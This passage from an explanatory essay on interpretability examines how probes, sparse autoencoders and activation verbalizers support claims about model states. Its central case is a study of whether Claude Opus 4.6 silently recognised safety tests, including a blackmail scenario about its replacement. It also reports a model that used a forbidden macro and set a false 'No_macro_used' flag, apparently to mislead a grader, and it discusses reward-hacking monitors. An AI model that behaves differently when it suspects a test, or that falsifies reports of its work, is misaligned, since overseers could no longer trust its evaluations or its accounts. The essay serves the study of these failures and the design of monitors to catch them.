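Shared errors can also make the correlation across a chain higher than the correlation at either link. If the property P and the label's predictions L each have a correlation of 0.8 with the feature, P and L can still correlate perfectly with each other, for instance if the labelling model recognises French from the passages and ignores the feature. Chen's best scorer predicted the activity of GPT-2 features from their labels with an average correlation of 0.33. If such a feature had a correlation of 0.8 with a property, the label's predictions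 could correlate with the property at anything from −0.30 to 0.83.

### Errors that come from joining the steps

Searching many features produces false positives that later steps may not remove. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Searching a dictionary of 131,000 features carries the same risk. If a test passes one irrelevant feature in 1,000, about 131 will pass by chance, and a labelling model can then write a plausible label for each.

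Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. For a chain of tools, a natural alternative is a network with random weights. Researchers could run the whole procedure on that network, from the search for features to the final explanation, and count how many equally confident claims the procedure produces.

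Interventions through a sparse autoencoder have a more technical problem. The autoencoder rebuilds an activation h as b + Dz, where z lists how active each feature is, D contains the features' directions and b is a constant. If a researcher changes z to z′ and inserts b + Dz′ into the model, the output may change simply because the autoencoder never rebuilt h exactly. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that leaves the reconstruction error in place:

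h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

The model's response then reflects only the change to the features, although the model might never produce the new activation on its own.

### What the data-processing inequality guarantees

The data-processing inequality is a theorem of information theory which holds that processing a signal can't add information about its source. Let T be a text that some tool writes about an activation h. The information that h and T jointly carry about a property P can be split in two ways:

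I(P;h) + I(P;T|h) = I(P;T) + I(P;h|T)

Here I(P;T|h) is what T adds for someone who already has h. If the tool wrote T from h alone, that term is zero. The last term can't be negative, so

I(P;T) ≤ I(P;h)

If the activations carry 0.9 bits about whether a passage is French, no explanation written from them can carry more. So if a reader can tell from the explanations which passages were French, the activations must have carried that information.

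This protection disappears if the tool also reads the passage, as a labelling model does. If X is the passage, the limit becomes I(P;T) ≤ I(P;h,X), and the passage alone is enough to show whether it is French. A labelling model could therefore write "French text" correctly even if the activations contained no information about language. Researchers need a baseline that reads the text without the activations, or a comparison in which the text stays the same and only the activations differ.

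A verbalizer receives only the activation, so the inequality applies to it, but this doesn't guarantee that its explanations are true. A verbalizer that always wrote "English" for French and "French" for English would carry just as much information as an accurate one, yet every explanation would be false. A verbalizer made from the model under study may also draw on its own training instead of the activation, as in the audit for a hidden objective.

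Inference poses a subtler problem. An activation that preserves the words of a passage carries information about everything those words imply, whether or not the model has inferred it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could draw such conclusions itself and describe structure that isn't there. The inequality can't rule this out, because it doesn't distinguish a conclusion from the evidence for it.

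### The steps and their tests

The whole chain involves six kinds of claim, and each needs its own test:

| Step | Claim | Test | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation to probe | The layer carries information about the property | New data that separates the property from its usual correlates | The probe fails once the prompt, topic or format stays the same |
| Information to use | The model's later computation depends on that information | Targeted interventions, with equally large changes as controls | The output stays the same, or changes through a pathway the model doesn't normally use |
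| Feature to label | The label names what the feature responds to | Hard negatives, shuffled labels and untrained networks | A label from another feature scores just as well |
| Label to effect | Raising the feature does what the label suggests | Steering at natural strengths, compared with other features | The behaviour named in the label disappears |
| Activation to explanation | The sentence is true of this activation | Equally specific false accounts, and a reader who has only the text | A false account scores as well, or the reader does |
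| Explanation to belief | The model accepts the proposition in the sentence | Situations that separate the proposition from its usual signs | The state follows wording or format, whatever the facts |

A test can show that a component is used without showing what it does. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with zebra finches. Briefly silencing one region of a finch's brain disrupts its song immediately, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The silencing also disturbed other regions, so the disrupted song was poor evidence of what the silenced region did.

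### Six levels of claim

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims on a similar scale. Their survey concerns superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. They number six levels:

| Level | What a researcher must establish |
|---|---|
| L1, representation | Some decoder predicts the property better with the activations than without them |
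| L2, accessibility | A decoder of a stated type recovers the property to a stated accuracy |
| L3, identification | The method recovers the direction itself |
| L4, functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation |
| L5, causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to |

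Shi and colleagues stress that the levels don't form a chain of logical implications. A property can be easy to decode even though the data don't determine its direction (L2 without L3). A reconstruction can preserve the model's behaviour without reproducing its computation (L4 without L6).

Their account of L2 also explains why a failed probe is weak evidence that a property is absent. Suppose a model stores two rare properties in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, where each f is 1 if its property is present and 0 otherwise. A decoder that treats positive values as the first property and negative values as the second is wrong only when both are present. If each property is present on 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the other, this decoder explains about 95 per cent of the variance in each. The best linear decoder explains 50 per cent, however rare the properties are.

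The two schemes only partly match. A probe reaches L1 or L2, and the test for use corresponds to L5. The table of steps has no row for L3 because it starts from a given feature, but the instability of sparse autoencoders shows that researchers can't take the feature for granted. A good reconstruction score for an NLA does not reach L4, because it measures the distance between two activations, not what the model does with them.

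Shi and colleagues start from a named property, such as "is written in French", and grade the evidence that a network represents it. Their scheme also has no separate level for whether an automatic label names the property correctly, or for whether the model believes anything.

### From a property to a belief

A model can represent French without representing the proposition that the user is French, and it can represent that proposition without believing it. Chalmers also distinguishes dispositional beliefs from occurrent judgements. A person has a dispositional belief, such as that Paris is the capital of France, even when asleep. In a network, such a belief would be stored in the weights. An occurrent judgement is active at a particular moment and would show up in the activations. Chalmers adds that belief comes in degrees, which philosophers call credences.

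The claim "the model suspects that it is being tested" therefore requires the model to represent the proposition *this conversation is a test*, to have enough credence in it to count as suspicion, and to be making that judgement at the time. The model could represent the concept *test* without suspecting that it is being tested, for example while considering the possibility, rejecting it or reading about someone else's test.

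Chalmers tries to avoid one dispute by speaking of generalised attitudes, which don't require a mind. On this view, even a thermostat can represent that the room is at 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. This makes it easier to say that a model has an attitude, but researchers still have to establish which proposition the attitude concerns and whether the model accepts it.

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, whom Chalmers cites, have proposed four standards for a belief-like representation in a language model: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. For a model's suspicion that it is being tested, accuracy would mean that the state representing the suspicion tends to be high when the model has good reason to think it is being tested. Coherence would mean that a high value for "this is a test" goes with a low value for "this is a real user". Uniformity would mean that the same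 state represents the suspicion for both a chemistry question and a story about blackmail. Use would mean that the model acts on that state.

### The claim that Claude suspected a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being evaluated. It matters because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than with real users. Researchers can look for remarks such as "this seems like a test" in what the model writes, but a model could recognise a test without mentioning it, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did.

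One of their tests checks whether the model will resort to blackmail after learning that an engineer called Kyle is going to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning showed no suspicion. But the verbalizer's text included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this across many transcripts, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated an explanation at each token. A grading model judged whether each explanation showed awareness of being evaluated, and one positive judgement was enough to flag the transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent. A separate grader looked for awareness in what the model had written.

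Nobody can observe what the model really believed, so the researchers made three changes that should have raised or lowered its suspicion.

The first compared seven evaluations of alignment and nine of capabilities with real conversations, including some that had been flagged as harmful. In one group of real conversations, from the coding tool Claude Code, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4 per cent), both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never voiced any awareness of being evaluated.

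Next, they steered the model. They took its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested, subtracted its activations on a matching control prompt, and added or removed the difference at every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, measured awareness rose when they added the difference and fell when they removed it.

Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice question about a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

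Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that their measure rises and falls with the model's suspicion. A score of 20 per cent does not mean that the model thought a test was 20 per cent likely or that it suspected one 20 per cent of the time. In the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the awareness the model expressed openly. Explanations of tokens right beside an open statement of suspicion omitted that suspicion, so its absence from the verbalizer's output is weak evidence that a model suspects nothing.

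### How far the numbers go

The control has only 50 transcripts, 2 of which were flagged, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per cent. An evaluation with a flag rate just above 5 per cent therefore can't be told apart from ordinary use.

Flagging a transcript on the strength of one explanation also magnifies small errors. If q is the chance of a false positive on one explanation, and these errors are independent, the share of transcripts flagged by mistake is

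1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

A false positive on one explanation in about 1,200 produces a rate of 4 per cent, and one in 225 produces 20 per cent. These rates are only a guide, because explanations from one transcript aren't really independent. The verbalizer or the grader could create a difference of that size by being only slightly more prone to error on benchmark questions than on ordinary conversations. A check of 186 explanations is too small to rule this out.

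The comparison provides good evidence that the activations carried some information about which transcripts were evaluations. The verbalizer worked from one activation at a time, so if errors don't explain the difference in rates, the data-processing inequality implies that this information was in the activations. The result is unsurprising because the two groups also differed in subject and format.

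The steering result is hard to interpret because the direction came from a prompt that openly mentioned testing, so the verbalizer's output may only reflect a concept that the researchers had just inserted. The result confirms that the verbalizer can detect that concept, but not that the concept was present before they inserted it. Better evidence comes from three alignment evaluations in which removing the direction also reduced how often the model's own output stated that it was being tested.

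Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. They prefer the verbalizer because the model might answer dishonestly, or might work out the answer only when asked. They speculate that a verbalizer given a single activation is less able to make inferences of its own. This is plausible when the clues are scattered across a long transcript, but much less so when one activation is enough to identify the format of a famous benchmark.

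### Suspicion or an artificial prompt

Šekrst and Geld accept that some state distinguishes evaluations from ordinary use. They object that the state could represent how artificial a prompt is or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, and that such a state would respond in the same way to all three changes.

Examples published with the study support this objection. The explanations graded as aware include "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question", which names a well-known set of science questions, and "Consistent with swebench task format", which names a coding benchmark. Both describe a format, and a person might write the same about a page of practice questions without believing that anyone was testing them. An explanation from the blackmail test, "This is a safety evaluation context", is closer to the claim the researchers want to make.

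The objection is weaker against the steering result, because the two prompts used to derive the direction differed in whether they mentioned a test, and not obviously in how artificial they were. The method also flagged few of the harmful conversations among the controls, which resemble some alignment evaluations in subject, so unpleasant subject matter alone doesn't explain the results. But real requests for harmful help are rarely artificial in the way a benchmark is, so these controls don't rule out artificiality as an explanation.

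The two readings are hard to separate because an artificial-looking prompt is good evidence of a test, and a model may suspect a test for that very reason. An experiment would have to vary how the prompt looks independently of what the model has reason to believe.

### A test that would separate the two readings

Researchers could invent two companies, Alder and Birch, and fine-tune two copies of a model on documents about them. One copy learns that evaluators stage every chat with an Alder customer, while chats with Birch customers are real. The other copy learns the reverse. Both copies then receive the same prompts, none of which mention testing. Each prompt comes from a customer of one of the two companies and is written like either an ordinary message or a benchmark question.

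The verbalizer should come from the original model, whose training included nothing about either company. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they did not study this carefully. For an Alder customer, the prompt and the verbalizer would be the same for both copies, so a consistent difference in the explanations would have to come from the activations.

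The two readings predict different results:

| Prompt | What the copy has learned | If the state is suspicion | If the state is artificiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message | The chat is real | Low | Low |
| Ordinary message | The chat is staged | High | Low |
| Benchmark question | The chat is real | Low | High |
| Benchmark question | The chat is staged | High | High |

Both explanations may be partly right. If the method flagged 4, 24, 20 and 40 per cent of transcripts in these four conditions, what the model had learned would account for a rise of 20 points and the format for 16.

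A positive result could still come from an association between a company's name and the idea of staging. To check for this, some messages should mention both companies, as in "I left Alder last year and I'm with Birch now" and "I left Birch last year and I'm with Alder now". Both messages contain the same names, but only one describes a staged chat. If the explanations change with the customer's current company, the activations distinguish the propositions and not just the concepts.

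Before interpreting a negative result, the researchers should ask each copy in a separate conversation which company's chats are staged. If the copies answer correctly but the explanations don't differ, the model may not have retrieved the fact during the chat, or the verbalizer may have missed it.

The last part of the test checks whether the model uses the state to choose an action. After the chat, a new message asks the model to close it with one command if it was staged and another if it was real. As in the rabbit experiment, the researchers edit the explanation of an earlier token, changing "staged" to "a real customer", and see whether the model picks the other command. Editing the words about format should not change its choice. If both predictions held, it would be reasonable to say that the state works like a belief that the chat is staged. The original claim about Opus 4.6 would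 still need its own evidence, because a model that can form such a belief may not have formed it in the blackmail test.

### How far practitioners rely on these tools

Developers already use these tools in decisions about real models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to audit Opus 4.6 before its release, and plan to check for unspoken evaluation awareness in future audits. Claude Mythos Preview, another audited model, had used a macro (a shortcut in code) after being told not to, and had added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The false statement was visible in the code, but the claim that it was meant to mislead a grader came from the explanations.

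Verbalizers require a lot of compute, which limits how widely they can be used. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so running one on every token of a model's training is impractical, whereas a probe needs only a weighted sum.

Leading interpretability teams have also changed their goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind said they had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to problems whose solutions they can test. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's earlier work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example.

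Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to aim for a full understanding of a network's mechanisms and now favours work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can reason more without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning less useful for catching problems. Tools that translate activations into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

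A monitor can work without the last steps of the chain. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The title attributes knowledge to the models, but the company's summary describes only an internal signal that accompanies the behaviour. Such a signal is enough to alert a person, as long as it still accompanies the behaviour when conditions change.

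Investigations after an incident need more than a monitor that correctly flags actions. Lindsey notes that they often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. If a model covered up a forbidden action during what looked like an exercise, investigators will want to know whether it believed the exercise was real, which the flag would not show.
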